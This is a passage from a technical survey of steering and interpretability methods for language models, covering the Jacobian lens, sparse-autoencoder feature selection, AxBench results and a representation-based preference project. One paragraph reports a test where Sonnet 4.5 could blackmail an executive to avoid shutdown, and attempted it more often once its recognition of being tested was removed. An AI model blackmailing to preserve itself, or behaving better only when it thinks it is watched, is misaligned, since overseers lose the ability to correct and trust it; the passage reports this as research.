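Adding the unembedding row for "been" at this layer raises the score of "been" by 0.5 and the score of "spider" by 1, so steering with the raw row would mostly promote the wrong token.

Projecting out the raw row for "spider" goes wrong in the same way. The steering vector $(3, 1)$ raises "spider" by 4. Projecting out the raw row leaves $(0, 1)$, which still raises "spider" by 1. Projecting out the J-lens vector instead leaves $(1, -1)$, which has no effect on "spider".

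*J-Space* (2026), an article that applies the lens to the open model Gemma 3 4B, shows a similar disagreement. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens lists continuations such as "been", "not" and "a" in the lower layers shown, and "spider" only after layer 26 of the model's 34. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24.

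### Fitting the lens

Each backward pass through the model gives one row of the Jacobian for every layer and position. A hidden state with 4,096 numbers therefore needs 4,096 passes per prompt, although many can run in parallel. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobians over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from ordinary text. With just 10 sequences, the lens was better than the logit lens at finding known intermediate concepts, and more data helped only modestly.

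Fitting a lens also requires choosing the layer where the derivative ends. The lens for Sonnet 4.5 stops at the second-to-last layer, because including the last block sometimes added noise. Holding the attention weights fixed while computing the derivative changed the results little, though it sometimes gave directions with a larger effect on the output.

In Sonnet 4.5, the lens is most useful from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. In earlier layers its word lists are mostly noise, and in later layers they mainly show the next token. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether early layers lack such content or the lens fails to find it. *U-Space* (2026) describes the R-Lens, a variant that changes the backward pass to reduce error buildup and gives cleaner readings in early layers.

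### Why the tuned lens gives different directions

The tuned lens also corrects for changes between layers, but it learns the correction from the model's final predictions. For each layer, it fits a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ so that decoding $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ matches those predictions as closely as possible.

A trained predictor can use anything that correlates with the right answer, even if the later layers don't use it. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state are always equal on ordinary text, and the later layers use only the first. The predictor can split its weight between them and predict just as well. But changing the second number has no effect on the output, so the derivative puts all the weight on the first, and only the derivative gives the right direction for steering.

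Gurnee and colleagues found a related difference on two-step questions. On one of them, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths, while the tuned lens showed the answer, "red", from 38% of the depth onwards. The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit and Jacobian lenses at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was the worst through most of the network. But projecting out the Jacobian-lens vector for an intermediate concept such as "Mars" changed the output about twice as much as projecting out the logit-lens or tuned-lens vector.

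In the first third of the network, the tuned lens barely corrects a direction because its matrix is close to the identity. Its advantage over the logit lens there comes from the bias $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

### Steering and swapping

We steer towards a token by adding its J-lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that a thought might have been implanted in its activations and asked it to report any it detected. They added the vector for one of 100 concepts at every position of the user's message. In most trials the model named the concept, such as "lightning", in its report without having written the word earlier in its reply.

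Most of their experiments swap two concepts instead. For a source token $s$ and a target token $t$, put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V$ and compute the coordinates $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse. Then exchange the two coordinates:

$$h' = h + V(\text{swap}(c) - c)$$

In the two-token example, $h = 1 \cdot (1, 1) + 2 \cdot (0, 0.5)$, so the coordinates are 1 and 2. Swapping them gives $2 \cdot (1, 1) + 1 \cdot (0, 0.5) = (2, 2.5)$. In a space with more dimensions, the part of $h$ at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

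Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. Swapping "spider" and "ant" changed its answer to 6. On 50 two-step questions of this kind, a swap with a random replacement from the same category made the replacement's answer the most likely one in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

A swap could also work because the vector for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8". To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the depths at which the two swaps worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8". The separation was less clear in a reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B, where the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts.

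The same edit should also work across different questions if it changes the concept itself. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about capitals, languages and continents, and did the same with months, animals and number words. The new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Most failures involved concepts whose J-lens vector had a low cosine with the hidden state before the edit, so this cosine is worth measuring before a swap.

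Swapping a concept's direction does not change every behaviour that involves the concept, even when the concept is clearly present. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages and, at the token positions of the question, swapped the direction for the passage's language with that of another language. With Spanish swapped for French, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Swapping a token's direction can therefore change a model's answers about a property of text without changing that property in its own writing. Similarly, steering with the vector for "formal" might make a model call a text formal without making its own writing more formal.

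Removing J-lens vectors can also have side effects. In a test scenario where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. After Gurnee and colleagues projected out the vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "benchmark", the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

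The edit may have removed the model's recognition of the test, or it may only have stopped the model from writing words that would have influenced its later reasoning. About 52 of the unedited runs also contained no mention of a test, and none of them led to blackmail. This is some evidence that the missing words don't fully explain the edit's effect.

Errors in a J-lens vector also matter more for editing than for reading. If the vector has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction the model uses, the concept can usually still be detected. But projecting the vector out leaves 36% of the concept's effect, and steering with it adds a component in unrelated directions that is 0.6 times the vector's length.

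### Behaviours with no single word

Projection removes a token's direction, whereas the Jacobian lens keeps the vocabulary tokens as coordinates and corrects each one's direction to account for later layers. How much this correction matters depends on how much of a vector's effect comes from those coordinates.

Gurnee and colleagues measured this by splitting ordinary concept vectors in two. To get each concept vector, they recorded the hidden state just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" the concept and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then approximated the vector as a sum of 16 J-lens vectors with positive weights, which accounted for only 6–7% of its variance.

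They scaled each part to the same size and tested it by asking the model to think of an item in a category and then name it. Swapping with the 16-token part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 88% for pure J-lens vectors and 5% for the remainder.

With vectors for unspoken intermediate concepts, the token part changed the answer in 61% of 90 two-step questions, and the remainder changed it in 28%. The remainder's rate fell to 6% when the researchers also held the concept's token coordinates at their original values in later layers. The remainder evidently worked mostly by causing later layers to write the concept back into those coordinates.

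For these concepts, removing the corrected token directions would remove most of the vector's effect. However, the experiments were biased toward this result because each one measured whether the model produced a particular word.

Refusal and honesty have no such word. The J-lens vector for "Sorry" is the direction that makes the model more likely to write "Sorry", now or later, and a model can apologise without refusing. The lens can help describe a refusal direction, but the direction must be obtained by other means. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) describes a direction by approximating it as a sum of a few J-lens vectors with positive weights, and by listing the tokens whose vectors have the highest and lowest dot products with it. If such a list for a refusal vector contained mostly "Sorry" and "I", the vector would probably depend on how replies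 begin.

The weights in such a sum depend on how many tokens we allow, because J-lens vectors, like raw unembedding rows, outnumber the dimensions.

Gurnee and colleagues also extended the lens to words that span several tokens. For a word $w$, they had Claude write short passages that end just before $w$ would naturally appear, and averaged the hidden states at the final position to get $\mu_w$. The direction is

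$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the states over all the passages and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" with these directions changed the composer's nationality from Russian to German, which swaps of the names' first tokens could not do.

Apart from the matrix in front, this formula is a difference in means. It could in principle use passages that end just before a refusal instead of passages that end before a word, but the researchers tested it only on words. It would also pick up any token or topic the passages shared. In early layers, it sometimes predicts the answer prematurely, as the tuned lens does.

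### Four directions at the same strength

None of these experiments compares a J-lens vector with a standard steering vector of the same length. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with images in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*. They trained a small network to turn each image patch into a vector that GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters, processes like a token embedding. They kept GLM-5.2's weights fixed.

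For pictures of a dog on grass, the logit lens ranked "grass" above "dog" on the dog's own patches until the middle layers, while the Jacobian lens ranked "dog" higher from layer 12 of 78.

Part of the logit lens's error was a general bias toward some words. In a comparison of six dog pictures with six cat pictures, it scored "dog" above "cat" on the cats' patches until about layer 45. The Jacobian lens separated the two animals starting at the first layer.

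Lee and colleagues then tried to make the model answer "cat" when it saw a dog. They scaled every direction to length 1 and added it at the dog's patches:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, \bar{n}\, \hat{v}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the scaled direction and $\bar{n}$ is the average norm of the hidden states at those patches. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 thus means an edit 20% as long as a typical state, at any layer. They used 12 images and steered each at two layers:

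| Direction | Where added | Trials that switched to "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian direction for "cat" | Dog patches | 22–24 of 24 |
| Unembedding row for "cat" | Dog patches | At most 1 |
| Average for cat images minus average for dog images | Dog patches | At most 1 |
| Random | Dog patches | At most 1 |
| Jacobian direction for "cat" | Words of the question | 0 |

The effect also held for turning cats into dogs, for other objects and for a second wording of the question. It was fairly specific, because the model's answers about the dog's colour were still correct in 11 of 12 trials.

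This is strong evidence that the raw unembedding row can be the wrong direction, although images are an extreme case. Image patch vectors enter the model no closer to its word embeddings than random vectors of the same length, whereas text vectors start much closer.

The failure of the difference in means is weaker evidence. Its averages cover the image tokens of whole pictures, so they probably include a good deal of background, such as grass and furniture. The comparison also fixes the steering strength at 0.2, and a less efficient direction might have worked at a higher strength.

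The same procedure failed on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models described the images correctly without steering, but at most 1 of 12 trials switched at each strength tried. Computing the Jacobian separately for each image or each position did not help, so averaging it was probably not the cause of the failure.

Lee and colleagues say that the Jacobian lens can read the directions correctly in these models even when steering with them doesn't change the output at any strength. Their measurements are less clear than that. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the lens distinguished dogs from cats only weakly, and less well in deeper layers. In the smallest model, it distinguished them only in the last layers. Steering may therefore have failed because the directions were poor.

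In principle, even a good direction may work for reading but not for steering. A derivative describes only the effect of small edits, which may be too weak to change the answer. The later layers may respond differently to an edit large enough to change it. Lee and colleagues also caution against attributing the difference between GLM-5.2 and the Qwen3 models to size, because the models come from different families and were trained on different reinforcement-learning tasks.

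### What averaging keeps and loses

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the size of the averaged effect is a product:

$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\, \rho_\tau(v)\, \rho_c(v)$$

The factor $a$ is the average size of the change that $v$ causes in the final states. The other two factors, which lie between 0 and 1, measure how much of that change remains after averaging over later positions in a text ($\rho_\tau$) and then over different texts ($\rho_c$).

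Suppose $v$ changes the final state by $(2, 0)$ at every position in half of all texts, and by $(-2, 0)$ in the rest. Then $a = 2$ and $\rho_\tau = 1$, but $\rho_c = 0$. The lens shows no effect from $v$, although $v$ has a large effect everywhere. If three quarters of the texts give $(2, 0)$ instead of half, the average change is $(1, 0)$ and $\rho_c = 0.5$.

The formula also helps explain why the token directions can account for so little variance. It doesn't depend on how much hidden states vary along $v$, and Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens selects can explain almost none of the variance or almost all of it.

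In four open models, the leading directions of $J_\ell$ scored highest on all three measures on new text and were more consistent than random directions. PCA directions often had large effects too. In Qwen3-14B, their effects matched those of the lens directions from about the sixth direction onwards, so the two methods differ more clearly in consistency than in effect size. These tests covered one layer per model and one dataset.

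This selection suits steering in some ways, because a steering vector has to work in many contexts and the lens favours directions that do. Averaging over later positions also weakens effects that change from one word to the next, which should reduce the influence of the immediate next token.

But the averaged Jacobian is a poor fit for behaviour that depends on a condition. If a direction leads to refusal after a harmful request and to something different after a harmless one, the average will understate both effects. For such behaviour, averaging the Jacobian over only the prompts where we want to steer would make more sense.

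### A failure on GPT-2

The lens may not work in small models. The reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B used only 25 prompts and gave results broadly similar to Anthropic's, but the lens did badly on GPT-2. The logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. Increasing the fitting data for GPT-2 small from 30 sequences to 150 made almost no difference.

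Predicting the next token is a poor test of the Jacobian lens, since the lens also does worst at this in Claude. The lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting tokens one to five places ahead, which is stronger evidence against it because averaging over later positions should help there. Neither test involved detecting unspoken intermediate concepts or steering, so the results do not show whether the directions would have worked for those purposes.

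The first few positions of a sequence often have hidden states with very large norms. In GPT-2 small, leaving out the first 32 positions when fitting the lens improved the typical rank of the correct token in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, which was still much worse than the logit lens. When fitting a lens to a small model, it therefore makes sense to try skipping early positions, and to check that the lens can find a known intermediate concept before steering with its vectors.

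## Separating token and context content with sparse autoencoders

Projection and the Jacobian lens both start from particular tokens, but a sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of tokens. It is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions from millions of hidden states, so that each state is close to a sum of a few of these directions. If some directions represent tokens and others represent behaviours, we could steer with only the behaviour directions.

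### Why tokens fill the dictionary

The network first encodes a hidden state $h$ as a long list of numbers $z$, then decodes $z$ back into an approximation of $h$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and in some versions small positive ones too. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. A dictionary for GPT-2 small, whose hidden states have 768 numbers, might have 12,288 features.

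A common training loss, given in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \beta \|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises total activation, which keeps most features at zero. (Top-k autoencoders instead keep only the $k$ largest activations.) Neither term depends on how the model uses the state, so the dictionary favours whatever is common and large.

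Suppose the word "the" fills 5% of positions and adds a vector of length 10 to the state, while a tendency to refuse appears at 1% of positions and adds a vector of length 3. A feature for "the" lowers the average squared error by $0.05 \times 100 = 5$. A feature for refusal lowers it by $0.01 \times 9 = 0.09$, so training reduces the error over fifty times as much by learning the token feature.

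Dooms and Wilhelm found this pattern in a public dictionary for GPT-2 small, which reconstructed common tokens more accurately than rare ones and with fewer active features. They estimate that 35–45% of the dictionary's features reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. The first 21 features at layer 8 included ones for "told", "example" and "recipe". A larger dictionary doesn't solve the problem, because each of its features tends to specialise in fewer tokens.

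These percentages count features in one dictionary for one small model. They do not measure how much of the hidden state is token identity.

### A separate vector for each token

Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is to give the autoencoder the current token for free. They add a lookup table with one learned vector $\ell_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary:

$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}} + \ell_t$$

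In the toy state $(12, 5)$, where the first number records the token, the table can supply $(12, 0)$ and leave the dictionary to explain $(0, 5)$. A feature for that token would then barely lower the error. Training works as follows:

1. Start $\ell_t$ at half the token's unigram state, which is the state the model computes for the token without any context.
2. Start the encoder at half the transpose of the decoder, so that the table and the dictionary each supply part of the reconstruction.
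3. Train everything together on ordinary text, with a learning rate up to 100 times higher for the table, because each of its vectors changes only when its token occurs.

At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the new autoencoders reconstructed activations as well as ordinary ones did, with about 25% fewer active features. Across layers 5 to 11, they reached the ordinary autoencoders' final quality 6–10 times faster. The table adds only 3–5% to the training time, but it roughly doubles the memory needed for dictionaries of common sizes.

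In Pythia-1.4B, Dooms and Wilhelm replaced the hidden state with its reconstruction and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose. The table reduced this rise from 7.6% to 4.5% at layer 12, from 8.1% to 5.5% at layer 16, and from 15.5% to 12.1% at layer 20. The relative reduction shrinks with depth, from 41% to 22%, as we would expect if the current token matters less in later layers. However, all these autoencoders were undertrained.

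The evidence that the remaining features are more interesting is weaker. In a blind test, Dooms and Wilhelm scored 20 features by hand for complexity, from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning. The table raised the average from 1.7 to 3.0 for top-k autoencoders and from 1.1 to 2.9 for standard ones. But the public dictionary, which has no table, scored 2.5, and with so few features, the gap between it and the autoencoders with the table could easily be chance. They call the scores preliminary.

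They did not test steering, so better reconstruction is all that their results establish. One way to test it would be to use the table to correct a difference in means $v$ whose examples end in different tokens:

$$v' = v - \left(\bar{\ell}_+ - \bar{\ell}_-\right)$$

Here $\bar{\ell}_+$ and $\bar{\ell}_-$ are the average table vectors for the tokens in the two groups. If the tokens match, the correction is zero, so it could help only where the tokens can't be matched.

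The correction would also fail to account for the predicted token, because the table depends only on the current token. For example, one feature in a dictionary trained with the table raises the scores of the full stop, the comma and "and". A dictionary can therefore lose many of its features for the current token but keep its features for the next token.

### AxBench

We also need to know whether a dictionary's directions, with or without a lookup table, steer better than a raw contrast. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made the largest direct comparison. It used two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models and took 500 concepts per layer from the automatic labels of features in Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders.

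The supervised methods, including the difference in means, learned each concept from 72 responses that contained it and 72 that did not. The dictionary method added the direction of the feature whose label matched the concept. Each method then steered the model on ten instructions per concept, five for choosing the steering strength and five for scoring the result. The overall score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of a language model's ratings for the concept, the instruction and fluency, so a zero on any of them gives zero overall.

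| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a few added weights) | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (vector trained on the examples) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Dictionary feature with the matching label | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
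| Dictionary feature that best detects the concept | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 |

The raw contrast beat the dictionary at every layer, and prompting beat both by a wide margin. Choosing the feature that best detected the concept in the examples did not help, so how well a feature detects a concept is a poor guide to how well it steers the model towards that concept.

Both methods were at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses that contained the concept, while the Gemma model being steered wrote those without it, in answer to different instructions. The difference in means therefore also includes the difference between the two models' writing styles. The dictionary was limited by its labels, which, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, often describe tokens and miss more abstract properties.

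### Choosing features by their effect on the output

A feature's label usually comes from the text that activates it, which may be a poor predictor of the effect of adding its direction. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measure what activates a feature separately from the effect of adding it. They decode each feature's direction with the logit lens and keep the top 20 tokens. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list.

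For the output score, they give the model the prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplify the feature. They take whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest, and compute

$$S_{\text{out}} = \left(1 - \frac{r'}{|V|}\right)p' - \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $p'$ and $r'$ are the token's probability and rank with the feature amplified, $p$ and $r$ are the corresponding values without it, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size.

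A layer-8 feature for "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Moderate steering with it had no clear effect, and strong steering produced "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it could make the model continue a story with "her hair a mess, but her hair was hers".

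Features had high input scores in the first half of the network and high output scores in the last third. Most features in between scored low on both. The hidden states show a similar shift from the current token to the next one.

Arad and colleagues then reran AxBench on the 9-billion-parameter model, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1:

| Layer | Dictionary in AxBench | Rerun, all features | Rerun, filtered | Difference in means in AxBench |
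|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 | 0.322 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.158 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of it appeared before filtering. At layer 31, the rerun alone raised the score by 0.247, and the filter added 0.083. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the higher baseline. They did not rerun the difference in means, whose score might have risen too. The filtered average leaves out every concept whose feature failed the filter, while the other methods' averages include all the concepts.

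A deeper problem for isolation is that the filter selects directions that promote particular tokens, because the output score measures whether a feature raises those tokens' probability. This suits a concept like "hair", but a feature for honesty might have no characteristic words and fail the filter even if steering with it worked.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suggest that the labels were the larger problem. They discarded the automatic labels and matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. For example, a feature for baseball should be active on many of the tokens in posts tagged "baseball" and on few tokens elsewhere. They kept the 50 best matches per forum and chose a steering strength for each.

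On several forums, these features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but less well than prompting. Dropping the output score from the selection made little difference. However, the 50 best matches are probably easy concepts, and prompting also scored higher with the new labels. The result shows that a dictionary contains some good steering directions, but it doesn't show that a dictionary has one for any given behaviour.

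*Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) fits a linear model to measured effects to predict how adding any vector changes the feature activations. It then builds a vector that raises one chosen feature while limiting changes to the others. This could in principle reduce unwanted token features if the dictionary represents them separately.

### Cleaning a difference in means

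We can use the dictionary to find and edit the unwanted parts of a difference in means instead of replacing it. Running the steering vector through the encoder, the obvious first step, gives misleading results. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) tried this on a corrigibility vector for Gemma 2 2B. The two strongest features had activations of 95.0 and 36.3. A vector of zeros produced the same top two features, at 89.1 and 35.9.

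The encoder's biases caused this because they offset a component that all hidden states share, and taking the difference in means had already cancelled that component. Lengthening the vector does not restore it. The encoder also cannot produce negative activations, so it cannot represent a feature being stronger on the negative examples, as 51% of the features active on the corrigibility prompts were.

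Mayne and colleagues propose encoding each example first and subtracting afterwards. Writing each state as its reconstruction plus an error $\epsilon$, the difference in means becomes

$$v = \sum_j (\bar{z}_j^+ - \bar{z}_j^-)\, d_j + (\bar{\epsilon}^+ - \bar{\epsilon}^-)$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$. The biases cancel and the coefficients can be negative. (*Disentangling Steering Vectors* takes another route and trains an autoencoder on steering vectors themselves, with no decoder bias.)

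Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use such a decomposition in a method called SDCV. They look for features whose average activation differs most between the two groups relative to its variance, and multiply the activations of the top $k$ by a factor $m$ of 10 to 100 before taking the difference in means. The result is

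$$v' = v + (m-1)\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} (\bar{z}_j^+ - \bar{z}_j^-)\, d_j$$

SDCV makes the selected features larger relative to the rest, without removing any. In Llama 3.1 8B, this increased the steering gain on all six behaviours tested, including from 18 to 24 percentage points for sycophancy, from 28 to 30 for corrigibility and from 20 to 36 for political speech. The corrigibility improvement amounts to one prompt, since each behaviour was tested on 50 prompts.

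SDCV, like Xenos and colleagues' filter, can't distinguish a behaviour from a token that always accompanies it, so it would amplify the features for that token.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) address this in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* by selecting features by their meaning. They built vectors for five behaviours in Llama 3 8B from 50 pairs of examples each. They then used GPT-4o-mini to classify every feature that was more active on the positive examples as relevant or irrelevant to the behaviour, based on the feature's description. On average, it classified 104 as irrelevant and fewer than 8 as relevant. The method subtracts a weighted sum of the irrelevant directions from each vector and adds relevant ones that the examples had missed.

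Across 250 test questions, the plain difference in means produced the target behaviour 114 times. Subtracting the irrelevant features alone raised this to 123, and adding the missing ones alone raised it further, to 132. Doing both raised it to 141.

The size of the gain is uncertain because the researchers tuned the method separately for each behaviour. The 98% they report for corrigibility is the highest score in a grid of 25 settings, most of which scored between 86% and 94%. Their subtraction also weights each irrelevant feature by its activation on the positive examples, not by the difference between its activations on the positive and negative examples. A feature with activations of 10.0 and 9.9 has almost cancelled, but the method still subtracts it with a weight based on 10.0, which could push the vector too far the other way.

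### The strongest results from 2026

The best dictionary vectors now outperform prompting on some tasks. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, describes each dataset by how often each feature is active in it. If a feature is active with probability $p$ in the target text and $q$ in the starting text, the difference between them is

$$H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(q)$$

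where $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome. This is zero when $p = q$ and about 0.53 bits for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The method estimates how adding a vector would change these probabilities, then adds features one at a time, choosing whichever brings the total difference down most. It skips any feature that would move the state too far from general text.

Morise used the vectors to make models ask one of seven kinds of question about a topic. These are the shares of questions of the right kind from Gemma-2-9B, taking the better of two layers for each steering method:

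| Kind of question | Morise's method | SDCV | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 80.0% | 78.0% | 97.5% |
| Causes | 100% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Scope | 92.5% | 75.5% | 25.5% |
| Consequences | 96.0% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Implementation | 100% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Evidence | 99.5% | 99.5% | 91.0% |
| Alternatives | 96.5% | 95.5% | 91.0% |

The new method beat prompting on five of the seven kinds, but the comparison favored the steering methods because Morise reports their best result over many coefficients. The gap between the two dictionary methods is mostly small.

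*A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) steers by adding a sum of dictionary features at randomly chosen positions. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the positions kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. In Gemma 2 2B, steering fewer positions also made the text less repetitive. This method beat prompting in five of six combinations of model and task.

Neither of these main comparisons includes a plain difference in means from the same examples, so we cannot tell how much the dictionary contributed. Steering vectors can also improve without a dictionary. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained vectors to make responses with a concept more likely than responses without it, and substantially narrowed the gap between steering and prompting on AxBench.

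### Telling a token detector from a cause of behaviour

Arad and colleagues' two scores help to sort features before steering with them:

| Input score | Output score | Likely role | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Detects a token in the text | "primary" |
| Low | High | Makes a token more likely | "hair" |
| High | High | Makes the model continue as if it had just read the token | "contact" |
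| Low | Low | Unclear from tokens alone | Most middle-layer features |

When Arad and colleagues amplified the "contact" feature, the model wrote "lenses" repeatedly, even though the feature's good scores on both measures suggested it would steer well. The feature changed the output by adding the current token "contact", after which "lenses" is a natural next word. Steered text is therefore worth checking for the feature's top token or words that usually follow it.

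A quick way to find detectors of the current token is to encode the unigram state of every token in the vocabulary, as Dooms and Wilhelm did. A feature that responds strongly to only a few tokens is probably such a detector.

Features for refusal or honesty may well fall in the last row. Both scores also depend on the logit lens, which is often unreliable before the late layers, so a low score in the middle layers is weak evidence that a feature has no effect. Using J-lens vectors to choose the 20 tokens might help.

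Even a high output score shows only that a feature promotes tokens. To find out whether the feature causes a behaviour, we have to amplify it on tasks where those tokens alone cannot produce the behaviour. Of the ten most influential features in Morise's safety vector, some responded to phrases such as "I cannot provide a" and others to polite phrases such as "Thank you for sharing". We could, for example, steer with a refusal feature that responds to "I cannot provide a" while preventing the model from writing that phrase, and see whether the model still refuses in other words.

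## Rotating and reflecting hidden states before comparing them

Representation Preference Optimisation, a project Clark published under the name wassname, fine-tunes a model by comparing its hidden states on good and bad answers. Clark thought that embedding and unembedding information dominated these states, so the method first applies a transformation, such as a rotation or a reflection, "in the hope that it will provide a more natural representation". Some of these transformations provably cannot separate token identity from other information, and although the others could, the project's results do not show that they did.

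### Training on outputs and on hidden states

The project compares itself with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of answers, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced. Suppose we want a model that earns a high reward $r(x,y)$ for its answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ without straying far from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. According to the derivation in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the best such model is

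$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets how closely it must stay to the original and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term in $Z(x)$, which cancels when we subtract the reward of the rejected answer $y_l$ from that of the preferred answer $y_w$. The loss therefore needs no separate reward model:

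$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the good answer and halving the probability of the bad one lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.626.

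This loss depends only on output probabilities. The DPO paper leaves open how well the result generalises to unfamiliar inputs, and wassname proposed that training on internal states would generalise better.

The project adds a LoRA adapter to a model and runs a chosen answer and a rejected answer through the adapted model, for example "4" and "2" as answers to "2+2". At each layer it records the hidden states $h_c$ for the chosen answer and $h_r$ for the rejected one, along with the original model's states $h_c^{\text{ref}}$ and $h_r^{\text{ref}}$. The preference direction is $d = h_c^{\text{ref}} - h_r^{\text{ref}}$.

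This is a difference in means for a single pair. The two answers use different tokens, so $d$ contains the difference between "4" and "2" as well as anything the model represents about correctness. Matching tokens is supposed to prevent this mixing.

The notes describe three losses:

- MSE moves the rejected state to where the chosen state used to be and holds the chosen state still: $\|h_r - h_c^{\text{ref}}\|^2 + \|h_c - h_c^{\text{ref}}\|^2$.
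- PrefVec moves $h_c - h_r$ further along $d$, within limits on how far the model may change. The results list several versions of it, with names such as "angle loss" and "abs_proj_loss".
- Rank applies a softmax to the entries of each hidden state, as if they were token scores, and uses a KL divergence to make the rejected state's distribution resemble the chosen one's.

Another group of methods keeps the DPO loss but restricts its gradient to the preference direction.

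### The transformations

The notes name the transformations but don't define them, and explaining them is still on the project's to-do list. The table gives the standard mathematical definition for each name.

| Transformation | Effect on a hidden state $h$ | Preserves distances and angles? |
|---|---|---|
| SVD, all directions kept | $V^\top h$, where $W = USV^\top$ for some weight matrix $W$ | Yes |
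| SVD, some directions dropped | $V_k^\top h$ | No |
| Orthogonal map | $Rh$, with $R^\top R = I$ | Yes |
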